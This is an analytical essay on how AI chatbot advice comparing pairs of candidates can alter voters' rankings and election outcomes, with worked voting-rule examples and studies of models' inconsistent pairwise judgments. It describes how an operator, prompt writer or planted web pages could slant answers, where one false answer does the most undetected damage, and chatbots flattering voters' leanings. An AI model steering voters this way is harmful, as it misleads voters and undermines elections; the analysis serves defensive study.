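# How an AI adviser that compares candidates for voters can steer an election, and how to bound that steering

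## The setting: voters who ask an AI to compare candidates

Voters have long taken advice on candidates from newspapers, parties, friends and printed guides. Some now also ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs write their answers using a language model, a statistical system trained on very large amounts of text. Here, an AI adviser is any such system that answers a voter's questions about candidates, whoever controls it. Its answers can change how some people vote, and those changes may alter who wins.

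Picture a voter with four names on her ballot and firm views about only some of them. Ranking all four at once is hard. Comparing two is easier, so she asks the chatbot which of two candidates suits her better, reads the answer, and goes on to the next two. Something close to this happened in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter who wanted to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, and was torn about how. Claude's advice was to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, and not for Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. (Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman went through to the general election.)

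Chatbots sometimes answer less bluntly. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, spends hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT says it shouldn't tell him how to vote but can investigate candidates by criteria he chooses, then compares the two Senate candidates on immigration. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, notes that chatbots often say they cannot give voting advice and suggest a party or candidate anyway.

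Voting advice applications began in the 1980s as paper questionnaires. Voters give their opinions on a set of policy statements, and the tool ranks the parties by how well they agree. Germans used the best-known one, Wahl-O-Mat, 14.8 million times before the 2024 European Parliament election. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) built a conversational version for the same election and tested it with 331 people. Users picked parties and topics, responded to up to ten statements, read how each of their stances fitted the chosen parties, and received a ranked list at the end. The older tools are fairly easy to check from outside because they use fixed statements and predefined party positions, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each person.

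### From a question to a winner

No standard model covers the whole chain from a chatbot's answer to an election result. Computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science that studies voting methods, supplies the ballots and counting procedures. A model of the whole chain must also include voters' questions and the chatbot's answers because, as Flanigan and Volić (2026) point out in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, classical voting theory treats preferences as fixed inputs, although campaigns, media, social networks and deliberation form them.

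Suppose that *n* voters choose among *m* candidates. Each voter has a true ranking, the order in which she would place all *m* candidates if she were informed and left alone, but she knows only part of it. There are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs of candidates (six pairs for four candidates, 45 for ten), and she has firm preferences on some of them. If she firmly prefers A to B and B to C, then to be consistent she must also prefer A to C. A pair is undecided if her firm preferences don't settle it, either directly or through such a chain.

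In a pairwise query, a voter asks the adviser which of two named candidates suits her better. The adviser names one of them or declines to answer. She can accept or refuse the answer. If she accepts it, she adds it to her firm preferences, along with whatever follows from it by consistency. When she stops asking, she settles the remaining pairs by guesswork, habit or party label and writes down a full ranking as her ballot. A voting rule, which is a fixed procedure announced beforehand, then picks a winner from the *n* ballots.

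An answer is slanted if it favors a candidate for reasons other than the ones the voter cares about. Uptake is the share of voters given a slanted answer whose ballot changes because of it. It can be lower than the rate of acceptance, since some voters accept an answer that matches what they would have guessed anyway and don't change their ballots. Answers are public if everyone who asks gets the same ones, so that a journalist or a rival campaign can read them and object, and private if they differ from voter to voter and other voters can't see them.

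The model leaves out much of how people actually vote. Voters often don't rank every candidate. Flanigan and Volić cite simulations in which about 35% of ranked ballots list only a first choice, matching an observed rate. Voters also act tactically, whereas the model assumes that each ballot lists the candidates in the order the voter has come to prefer. The Los Angeles voter, for example, wanted to know whom to back to keep Pratt out, rather than whom she liked better.

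The true ranking is the most debatable part of this setting. Nobody observes it, but a researcher can estimate it, for example from the voter's stated positions on issues. Any claim that an answer moved a ballot away from what the voter "really" wanted is only as reliable as that estimate. Some voters may have no settled ranking. The concept is still useful, because without some reference point we can't distinguish an adviser that misleads voters from one that informs them.

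### Four ways to count the same ballots

How much a changed ballot matters depends on the voting rule, and the rules differ more than most voters suspect. Flanigan and Volić illustrate this with eleven voters and four candidates, A, B, C and D. Reading each ranking from best to worst:

- one voter ranks A C B D
- one voter ranks A C D B
- four voters rank C A B D
- five voters rank B D A C

**Plurality**, the rule in most American and British elections, counts only first places. B has five, C four, A two and D none, so B wins.

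**Borda**, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 1770s, awards points by position. With four candidates, first place earns three points, second two, third one and last none. B wins again, with 20 points to A's 19.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda, compared candidates in pairs, counting how many voters ranked each one above the other. Here A beats B by 6 to 5, C by 7 to 4 and D by 6 to 5, so A is the **Condorcet winner**, the candidate who beats every rival head-to-head. An election may have no Condorcet winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

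**Copeland's rule** handles that possibility by giving each candidate one point for every head-to-head contest won and, in the usual version, half a point for every tie. It elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. On the eleven ballots, A wins three contests, C wins two (over B and D, both by 6 to 5), B wins one (over D, by 10 to 1) and D wins none.

**Instant runoff**, which several American jurisdictions use, works in rounds. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of those ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it. D has no first places and drops out first. A drops out next, and both of A's ballots pass to C, their second choice. C then beats B by 6 to 5.

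| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | B |
| Borda (points) | 19 | 20 | 16 | 11 | B |
| Copeland (head-to-head wins) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Instant runoff (last round) | out | 5 | 6 | out | C |

So the same eleven voters elect three different candidates. Under Borda, B wins even though six of the eleven prefer A to B. The five who prefer B all rank D between B and A, so B gets two more points than A on each of their ballots, or ten in all. Of the six who prefer A, four rank A directly above B, which gives A a one-point lead on each ballot. The other two ballots give A leads of two and three points, for a total of nine. B therefore beats A by one point because of where voters rank C and D, neither of whom comes close to winning under Borda.

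An adviser could therefore affect a contest between two candidates by answering questions about a third. Other voting methods share this weakness with Borda. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, if a method of combining rankings avoids dictatorship and respects unanimous preferences, the group's order of two candidates can depend on how voters rank the others.

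The profile exaggerates how often the rules disagree. Flanigan and Volić report that instant runoff and Condorcet methods pick the same winner more than 99% of the time in a database of about 3,000 real ranked-ballot elections from the United States, Scotland and Australia. The profile is useful as a small test case in which every contest is close enough to follow by hand.

### Counting what has changed on a ballot

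A ballot's ranking distortion is its number of reversed pairs, which are pairs of candidates whose order on the ballot is the opposite of their order in the voter's true ranking. Suppose a voter's true ranking of three candidates is X Y Z. The ballot Y X Z has one reversed pair, X and Y. The ballot Z X Y has two, because it puts Z above both X and Y. The ballot Z Y X reverses all three pairs. Statisticians call the number of reversed pairs the Kendall tau distance. It equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbors that turns one ranking into the other, and with *m* candidates it ranges from zero to *m*(*m* − 1)/2.

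Now let the same voter ask for help. She is firm that X is better than Y and has no idea where Z belongs. She asks about X and Z only. The adviser names Z, contrary to her true ranking, and she accepts. With Z above X and X above Y, consistency puts Z above Y as well, and her ballot reads Z X Y. Its distortion is two, and the two reversed pairs came about differently. She asked about X and Z. She never asked about Y and Z, and the adviser never mentioned Y. It is worth keeping separate tallies for this reason:

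total ranking distortion = reversed pairs she asked about + reversed pairs she did not ask about

The number of reversed pairs weights all pairs equally, but a voting rule may not. X Z Y and Y X Z each reverse one pair in the true ranking, X Y Z. Under plurality, a voter who reports X Z Y still votes for X, as they would with the true ranking, but a voter who reports Y X Z votes for Y.

Advice can also bring a ballot closer to the voter's true ranking. Suppose she hasn't decided how to rank a pair of candidates, its order doesn't affect any other pair, and she would otherwise toss a coin. She would get the order wrong half the time, so the expected distortion from that pair is ½. Accepting an answer that agrees with her true ranking lowers the distortion to 0, while accepting one that disagrees raises it to 1. In this simple case, a faithful adviser does as much good as a contrary one does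 harm, so a voter who refuses all answers avoids the possible harm but also loses the possible benefit.

(The voting literature uses the word "distortion" for something else: how much worse the winner is for voters in total than the best available candidate would have been. The name for that quantity here is the welfare ratio.)

### Who might do the steering

The company that runs the chatbot, its operator, is the most obvious party that could steer voters. Erikson observes that an owner could decide to promote certain parties or views through the product, and that financial incentives might have the same effect without any political intention. OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Erikson worries that such a system could place sponsored political content in answers, or let campaigns vary their message across narrowly targeted groups, in answers that others would not see. Governments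 with power over an operator could also steer voters. Many of the popular chatbots are American-owned, so most other countries have little say over a growing source of their citizens' political information.

Someone other than a chatbot's operator may write the instructions it works under. Zhu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-4o into a voting adviser without retraining it, using custom prompts, which are written directions the system receives before the user's own words. They did this for civic education, but a partisan could use the same method. In experiments where chatbots were instructed to argue for one side, some people changed their planned votes. NPR found voters using chatbots to build tools that help others look up their ballots. People who use such a tool have to trust whoever wrote its instructions, as well as anyone who breaks in and alters them.

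Someone can also influence a chatbot's answers by changing the sources it reads, without altering the chatbot itself. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes "data voids", topics with so little reliable information that a few planted pages can shape the answers. Races for minor offices seem likely to be data voids because they draw little press coverage, and several of the voters NPR interviewed said these were the races for which they relied on chatbots.

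Finally, a comparison may be slanted without anyone intending it. A language model can absorb the biases of the text it learned from, and it has more information about some candidates than others. In Johnson's conversation, ChatGPT listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on border enforcement and immigration bills. For the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, it said it had found less detailed material and had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions. That was careful, but it still left the voter knowing less about one candidate than the other. Chatbots also tend to please their users. Rafael Batista, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, warned that a chatbot might select material that reinforces the way a voter already leans, so that she leaves "more confident, without necessarily learning more". In the model's terms, the adviser repeats the voter's own guess back to her, which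 turns it into a firm preference.

An accidental slant can matter as much as a deliberate one. Scattered errors partly cancel across many voters, because some help one candidate and some another, but a consistent slant adds up. Outsiders also find it hard to tell the possible causes apart because, as Batista noted, AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial systems or how those systems choose their sources. You don't need to know the cause to work out the effect on an election, but you do need to know it to choose a remedy, because a rule that binds the operator will not stop a stranger from planting web pages.

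### How many voters ask, and how many rely on the answer

Chatbot use is common, but asking chatbots about elections is still fairly rare. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that about four in ten US adults used chatbots to search for information and 13% used them to get news. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the November midterms, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 people between October 12 and 18.

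Of that 8%, 76% sought candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had come across, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the same survey. Another 40% sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, though these groups overlap. That 40% is about 3% of all U.S. adults, which is the closest thing to a current American figure for voters who want a chatbot's help with the choice itself. The figure is rough because the 40% rests on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, and "how to choose" could cover people who want a method as well as people who want a candidate's name.

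British figures for this use are somewhat higher. In *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026) surveyed Scots in the week before the May 2026 parliamentary election. Seven percent had used a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for, including 13% of those aged 16 to 24, while 71% had never used one for anything to do with the election. For the United Kingdom as a whole, Erikson reports that before the May local elections nearly 5% had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to it.

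Looser survey questions produce higher figures. In May, caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% of registered US voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, nearly double the share of adults who told Pew in October that they were doing so. The polls asked different questions of different populations, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how many people dropped their plans, but planning to use a chatbot is weaker evidence of use than having used one. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) also reports intentions. Of 1,220 people, 10% thought it likely that they would ask an AI tool for election advice, and 77% thought it unlikely.

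The survey figures may understate exposure. de la Fuente and colleagues put the share of Americans who read AI-generated summaries of search results at 60%, and many of these people would truthfully say they have never consulted a chatbot about an election. But a search summary answers a pairwise query only if the voter typed one in.

Polls suggest that voters are cautious about relying on a chatbot's answers. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 11% of US adults got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, nearly double the 2024 share. Only 7% trusted such information a great deal or quite a bit, the lowest of fifteen sources, and 4% would turn to a chatbot first to check news about the midterms. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help pick a candidate. More than a third were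 comfortable with it, many times the number who seem to have used one this way, so use could rise quickly.

None of these surveys measures whether voters follow a chatbot's advice. Someone who says she distrusts chatbots may still put Bass above Raman because one told her to, and someone who asks for advice may ignore it. Measuring the effect takes an experiment that compares what voters do with and without the slanted answer. The surveys do show that in the United States in late 2026, roughly one adult in thirty was asking chatbots for help with the choice, and nearly twice as many were asking where the candidates stood on issues.

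Whether a pool of that size can change the winner depends on how many ballots move, in which direction, and how close the contest is under the voting rule in use. A second question is whether candidates the voter never asked about also change places on her ballot, as Y and Z did above, which can happen even when the winner stays the same. The third question is what limit on an adviser's influence, over an electorate or a single voter, can be guaranteed when the people who run elections or regulate advisers cannot read their private conversations.

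## How one answer changes the rest of a voter's ranking

In the earlier three-candidate example, one answer also changed the order of a pair the voter never raised. This happened because of a consistency rule called transitivity. How far an answer's effect spreads depends on what the voter already believes. The extent is easy to check by hand because it follows from transitivity alone, without any published theorem.

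### When the other pairs were undecided

Suppose six people are running, three sitting council members and three challengers. A voter firmly ranks the council members a1 above a2 above a3 and the challengers b1 above b2 above b3, but she doesn't know how any council member compares with any challenger. That leaves nine undecided pairs, and 20 rankings of all six candidates fit her two rankings.

She asks about a3, her least favorite council member, and b1, her favorite challenger, and the adviser names a3. Every council member must then be better than every challenger, so this one answer settles all nine pairs and leaves a single ranking, a1 a2 a3 b1 b2 b3. If she had asked about a1 and b3 instead and the adviser had named a1, she would have settled only that pair, because her favorite council member being better than her least favorite challenger implies nothing about the other pairs.

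In general, the answer "x above y" puts x, and everyone the voter firmly ranks above x, over y and everyone she firmly ranks below y. The number of pairs it settles is the product of the two groups' sizes, minus any pairs between them that she had already settled. The answer can't contradict a firm preference, because if she already ranked someone in the second group above someone in the first, she would also have ranked y above x, and that pair was undecided. Here she had settled none of the pairs between the groups, so naming council member number *i* over challenger number *j* settles *i* × (4 − *j*) pairs. In each cell below, the first number applies if the adviser names the council member and the second if it names the challenger.

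| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 or 3 | 2 or 6 | 1 or 9 |
| a2 | 6 or 2 | 4 or 4 | 2 or 6 |
| a3 | 9 or 1 | 6 or 2 | 3 or 3 |

Asking whether a voter ranks a3 above b1 settles nine pairs if the answer is yes and one if it is no. The most surprising answers settle the most pairs. Here a yes is surprising because only one of the 20 rankings has a3 above b1.

Spread is not harmful in itself. If the voter's true ranking puts all three council members first, a truthful answer about a3 and b1 means she doesn't have to ask anything else. But suppose her true ranking is a1 b1 a2 b2 a3 b3. Then "a3 above b1" is false, and it settles six of the nine pairs correctly and three incorrectly, including the pair she asked about.

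Reversing three pairs is only slightly worse than having no advice, since a voter who picked at random among the 20 rankings would reverse 2.4 pairs on average. But random picks could favor either group, while all three of these reversals favor council members. The same happens on the ballot of every similar voter who accepts the false answer. For some voters, the gap between the false answer and guessing is wider. If all three challengers belong above all three council members, the false answer reverses nine pairs, while guessing would reverse 4.5 on average.

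### When the voter already had a ranking

Suppose a voter has ranked all the candidates and is sure of her ranking, which puts y above x with *k* others between them. If the adviser convinces her that x is better than y, any new ranking she adopts must also reverse at least *k* other pairs of candidates.

To see why, suppose the voter's old ranking put y above x with *k* candidates between them, and take any new ranking that puts x above y. For each candidate z in between, the old ranking had y above z and z above x. The new one can't keep both, because transitivity would then put y above x, so it reverses at least one of these pairs. The reversed pairs are all different because each contains a different z. Counting the pair x and y, the two rankings differ in at least *k* + 1 pairs.

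The voter must reverse at least *k* + 1 pairs to move x above y, and she can do it with exactly that many. If she lifts x to just above y and leaves everyone else in order, x passes y and the *k* candidates between them, and no other pair changes. For example, Y P Q X becomes X Y P Q, which reverses three pairs. She could also reverse three pairs by dropping Y to just below X, which gives P Q X Y, or by moving both to between P and Q, which gives P X Y Q. In general there are *k* + 1 equally small changes, and they affect the candidates in between differently. P falls from second place to third in the first ranking but rises to first in the other two, which may matter once the ballots are counted.

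If the old ranking was her true one, her ballot's distortion is now at least *k* + 1 pairs, and she asked about only one of them. With ten candidates, persuading her that her last choice is better than her first reverses at least nine of the 45 pairs.

Numerical scores do not prevent this. In *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives*, Szybowski, Kułakowski and Ernst (2023) studied a dishonest expert who states how much better each option is than each other option. An option's score is the average of its comparisons. They proved that the smallest change to the comparisons that ties two options leaves every other option's score unchanged. In their example, the five scores are 3.8, 1.2, 0.2, −1.8 and −3.4. Tying the second and fourth options moves both to −0.3. The third option keeps its score of 0.2 but now ranks above the second. If the expert then moves the fourth option just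 ahead of the second, the new order has two reversed pairs, which is *k* + 1 for one option in between.

### One false answer while sorting

A voter with many candidates is unlikely to ask about every pair. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, but she can sort them with at most 17 questions by binary insertion. She keeps a sorted list and compares the next candidate with the one in the middle. From the answer, she learns which half of the list the candidate belongs in, and she repeats this within that half until she finds the right place. She infers the order of the pairs she skips by transitivity, so if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, she places A above C.

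Suppose a voter has seven candidates in the right order, c1 to c7, and must place an eighth, N, who belongs last. She asks the adviser to compare N with c4, and it falsely says N is better, so she searches only the upper half of the list, c1 to c3. She asks about c2, then c3, and the adviser truthfully says that both are better than N. She therefore places N between c3 and c4, fourth of eight and wrongly above c4, c5, c6 and c7. She asked about only one of these four reversed pairs. The two true answers could not correct the false one, because N belonged in the half she had stopped searching.

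This is the same minimum as before, with c5, c6 and c7 between c4 and N. If the false answer had instead come at the second comparison, between N and c6, it would have put N sixth and reversed two pairs. A false answer at the third would have put N seventh and reversed one. An early error reverses more pairs in a longer list. With 15 candidates already in order, a false first answer about a newcomer who belongs last reverses eight pairs.

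The voter sees nothing wrong because her three answers are consistent. She would have needed a redundant question, such as one about N and c5, to find a contradiction.

*Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2018) studies how well anyone can sort when each comparison has a small fixed chance of being wrong and nobody can repeat it. This resembles a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer whenever the voter asks. Perfect sorting is then impossible, so the paper measures dislocation, the distance between an item's place and its correct place. In the voter's ranking, N is four places off and c4 to c7 are one place off each, for a total of eight. The others stay put because a misplaced newcomer displaces only the items it lands on the wrong side of. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) also uses this fact.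 With high probability, the 2018 paper's method keeps the total dislocation roughly proportional to the number of items, and the largest single dislocation roughly proportional to the logarithm of that number. But this guarantee assumes that errors strike at random, so it doesn't cover an adviser that deliberately gives its one false answer in the first comparison.

### When the answers form a cycle

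So far the voter has made her ranking consistent again after each answer. Suppose instead that she ranks A above B and B above C, accepts that C is better than A, and changes nothing else. Her preferences now form a cycle. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic warning about such cycles, the "money pump". In a money pump, a person makes a series of trades, each of which she finds acceptable, and ends up where she started with less money. A ballot can't record a cycle, so the voter has to give up at least one of her three preferences to fill it in.

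There are three places to break it:

- dropping "C above A" gives A B C
- dropping "A above B" gives B C A
- dropping "B above C" gives C A B

Each repair gives up one comparison, so they all fit her current beliefs equally well. But if her true ranking is A B C, the first repair leaves no pairs reversed, while each of the others leaves two. The false answer can therefore do no damage or a lot, depending on which repair she chooses.

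Majority votes can produce the same kind of cycle, so voting theory has rules for turning cyclic comparisons into a ranking. Slater's rule picks the ranking that overturns the fewest comparisons. The Kemeny–Young rule also weights each comparison by how decisive it was. Ranked Pairs accepts comparisons from the most decisive to the least, skipping any that would complete a cycle. *p-orderings* (2025) treats all three as one family.

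For a single voter, the natural measure of a comparison's decisiveness is how sure she is of it. Under Slater's rule her three repairs tie, because each overturns one comparison. Under Ranked Pairs she gives up the comparison she trusts least, which need not be the one that came from the chatbot. Suppose she is certain that she prefers A to B, the chatbot has made her very confident that she prefers C to A, and she is only fairly sure that she prefers B to C. She drops her preference for B over C and ranks the candidates C, A, B, so B is now below C even though the chatbot never mentioned B.

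A model's confidence is a poor reason to keep its answer. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) had GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, judge which of two European parties was more right-wing. In 74% of cases it gave a probability below 1% or above 99%, which they say fits a known pattern of overconfidence. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, was that extreme in 16% of cases. A voter sees only the wording of the answer, not these probabilities.

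One false answer can also create several cycles at once. If a voter has compared every pair and then accepts "x above y" against her ranking, each of the *k* candidates in between forms a three-way cycle with x and y. With the eight candidates above, the answer that N is better than c4 would create three. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses such cycles to judge whether a model's answers are fit for building a ranking. Its measure, the coefficient of consistency, dates from 1940 and is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest number possible. For eight candidates the maximum is 20, so three cycles give 0.85. The lower the coefficient, the more the final ranking depends on how someone resolves the contradictions.

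Pokharel and colleagues also note that the coefficient can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. An adviser that picks N over every rival and is truthful about everyone else produces no cycles, so it gets a perfect score of 1.

### Contradictions in the models' own answers

An AI adviser can give a false answer by accident. Language models often give inconsistent answers when they compare things in pairs, and if a voter accepts a false one, it affects the rest of her ranking just as a deliberately false answer would.

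A simple test is to ask each question twice, swapping the two options the second time. If the verdict changes, one of the two answers must be wrong. So if a voter names the candidates in random order, the chance of a wrong answer is at least half the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) ran the test closest to voting in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*. They asked models from three open-weight families to stand in for 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults and choose between pairs of policy proposals that those people had already judged. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices, so at least 6% to 16% of answers were wrong about what the person would prefer. In the French and Brazilian runs, two of the families leaned toward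 the proposal listed first and the third toward the one listed second. Telling one model that the ends of its left–right scale meant "extreme left" and "extreme right" changed between a fifth and just over a quarter of its choices. These models were imitating voters rather than advising them, and they compared proposals rather than candidates, so the rates for voting advice could be higher or lower.

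Order matters more when the options are hard to tell apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models chose between summaries of the same news article that were almost paraphrases of each other. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict for 24% of pairs with the most consistent model and 53% with the least consistent. In seven of eight set-ups, the models favored whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Letting them answer "equal", with no other change, increased the total disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight set-ups, partly because models called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other.

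Other tests have found smaller effects. In an audit in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the option listed first gained only about 2 percentage points, although order effects reached 23 points for one model, gpt-5-mini, on yes/no questions. Zhao, Wang and Peng had already found in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) that GPT-4o changed its choice between two exam answers about a third of the time when they swapped the order of the answers.

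How much these errors distort a voter's ranking depends on which pairs they affect. A false answer about two candidates who are neighbors in her true ranking need not reverse any other pair, whereas one about her first and last choices reverses many. In simulations from *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), among judges that agreed with people equally often, those whose errors fell on distant pairs produced much worse rankings. Somewhat reassuringly, the models tested in the paper were more consistent on distant pairs. When comparing school texts and student essays that people had already rated, GPT-5.4 mini and nano kept their verdict after a swap for 62% to 74% of the closest pairs and for 84% to 96% of the pairs furthest apart.

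Pokharel and colleagues got less reassuring results when they had three small open models set priorities among homeless households and emergency patients. The share of cycles stayed about the same as the lists grew. If errors fell almost entirely on close pairs, cycles should have become rarer, because most sets of three in a longer list would contain no close pair. The difference may be partly because their models were weaker. It may also be because people largely agree on which of two texts is easier to read, but not on which of two households needs help more. Choosing between candidates seems closer to the second task, at least for voters who care about several issues at once.

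Direct counts of cycles vary even more. An adviser that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, on average.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compared long written answers to the same question and reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Brocai and Becker, who counted changed verdicts as ties, found no full cycles in any of their six models. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of sets of three, but they counted only sets in which all three verdicts stayed the same after a swap. Fewer than half of the sets met that condition in every set-up, and in the worst only 117 of 800 did.

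An adviser can therefore have a low count even when the order of the names strongly affects its answers. Suppose it always picks the candidate the voter mentions first. If she asks about A or B, then B or C, then C or A, its answers form a cycle. If she words the last question as "A or C" instead, she gets the ranking A, B, C, which reflects only the order in which she typed the names.

Models are less consistent on questions of value, which are closer to what a voter asks, than on the text comparisons. Wasson and colleagues had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, across seven kinds of violation. A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices, meaning that the model picked the higher-ranked violation more often than not in every pair. Only 8 sets fitted when the researchers required the model to pick it at least 90% of the time. Swapping the order of the options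 changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five, but its ranking stayed the same in only three of its six comparisons. Extended reasoning, which the researchers did not use, might have changed some answers.

Averaging each model's choices over all its sets made four of the five models appear to have a stable ranking, but that ranking matched none of the individual sets. An auditor who averaged a chatbot's answers about candidates could likewise mistakenly conclude that it ranks them consistently, even if no voter received the averaged ranking.

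Random noise doesn't explain all of this. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that seven open-weight models, given repeated pairwise questions, were more inconsistent than one ranking plus noise could produce, even with the wording and order held fixed. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. The paper suggests that a model may hold several rankings, each consistent in itself, and switch between them from answer to answer. If so, a voter who asks three questions may be combining answers from different rankings.

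Stronger models seem to be more coherent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 20 models that chose which tasks to perform, cycles became less common as capability rose. But coherent answers can still be wrong. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) asked seven commercial and open models which of four Japanese or South Korean parties put the most emphasis on an issue. When the models' separate descriptions of each party pointed to a leader, the direct comparison agreed 86% of the time. Measured against the parties' manifestos, the models named the right party 58% of the time, compared with the 22% they would have scored by always naming the same party.

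Random errors and deliberately chosen ones do different amounts of damage when a voter sorts candidates. In the earlier example, N belongs last, below seven candidates who are already sorted. If each answer has a one in ten chance of being false, comparing N with all seven reverses 0.7 pairs on average. Binary insertion, which takes three questions, has the same average because it goes wrong less often (27% of the time rather than 52%) but reverses more pairs on average when it does. An adviser that chooses which answer to falsify can do more damage under binary insertion. One false answer about c4 reverses four pairs and leaves no contradiction. If the voter asks about all seven instead, the same false answer reverses only one pair, and her answers about c5, c6 and c7 all contradict it.

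## How changed rankings change the winner

One voter who accepts one false answer can change who wins. In the eleven-voter profile from Flanigan and Volić, this is true under all four voting rules. Suppose its ballots are the voters' true rankings. Five voters rank B D A C, four rank C A B D, one ranks A C B D, and one ranks A C D B. Plurality and Borda elect B, Copeland's rule elects A, and instant runoff elects C. The altered versions below are not published results, but anyone can check them by recounting the ballots.

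### The smallest changes that work

The smallest change to a ballot is a swap of two adjacent candidates, which changes the order of only that pair. Under instant runoff, one such swap changes the winner. If the adviser convinces the voter who ranked A C B D that B is better than C, her ballot becomes A B C D. D is still eliminated first and A second, but her ballot then goes to B instead of C, and B beats C by 6 to 5.

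Under Copeland's rule, one swap can only produce a tie. If a voter who ranks the candidates C, A, B, D swaps A and B, B beats A by 6 to 5. A still beats C and C still beats B, so the three form a cycle and tie with two head-to-head wins each, and there is no Condorcet winner. If the same voter then moves B above C, B beats all three rivals and wins outright.

Changing the winner outright also takes two swaps under plurality and Borda. Under plurality, B leads C by five first places to four. If one of A's two supporters swaps A and C, C ties with B, and if the other does the same, C wins by 6 to 5. Under Borda, B leads A by 20 points to 19. No voter ranks B directly above A, so no single swap can both raise A and lower B. If two of the voters who rank B D A C swap D and A, A wins by 21 points to 20.

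Counting swaps makes these results look safer than they are, because one answer can reverse several pairs. One answer to one voter is enough under every rule:

| Rule | Winner | Swaps needed | Voter | Answer she accepts | Her new ballot | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B | 2 | B D A C | C above B | C B D A | C, 5 to 4 |
| Borda | B | 2 | B D A C | A above B | A B D C | A, 21 to 19 |
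| Copeland | A | 2 | C A B D | B above C | B C A D | B, three wins |
| Instant runoff | C | 1 | A C B D | B above C | A B C D | B, 6 to 5 |

In two of these cases, the result depends on how the voter changes her ranking to match the adviser's answer. The plurality voter could drop B to last place instead of lifting C to first, which gives D A C B and leaves B and C tied with four first-place votes each. The Copeland voter could drop C below B, which gives A B C D, and A would still win. The adviser doesn't control this choice unless it also suggests a full ranking.

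Under Borda, the adviser's answer about two candidates can decide a contest between two others. Suppose a voter who ranks the candidates C A B D accepts that D is better than C. She can adjust her ranking in three equally small ways, to D C A B, A D C B or A B D C. Changing it to A D C B gives A one more point and B one fewer, so A wins by 20 to 19. With either of the other two, B still wins. Someone who checked only what the adviser told voters about the front-runners, A and B, would find nothing wrong.

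### Why the rules differ

Each of the eleven ballots has three pairs of adjacent candidates, so there are 33 possible swaps. Only one changes the winner outright, but many produce a tie that could change the winner.

| Rule | Swaps that change the winner | Swaps that produce a critical tie |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 7 |
| Borda | 0 | 19 |
| Copeland | 0 | 4 |
| Instant runoff | 1 | 4 |

Borda awards points for every position, so more than half of the swaps close the gap between A and B, though each closes it by only one point. Plurality counts only first-place votes. Copeland's rule compares every pair of candidates, but a changed ballot matters only if it tips a majority, and a single swap can tip only one of A's three majorities, the one over B.

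Under instant runoff, a voter's lower choices count only after her favorite is eliminated. Nobody ranks D first, so the only ballots that pass to another candidate are the two that rank A first. The order of the other nine voters' second, third and fourth choices makes no difference. An adviser could reverse all those pairs without changing the winner, yet change it by reversing a single pair for the right voter. The four ties in the table come from C's supporters. If any one of them swaps A and C, those two candidates tie, and if C is then eliminated before A, A beats B.

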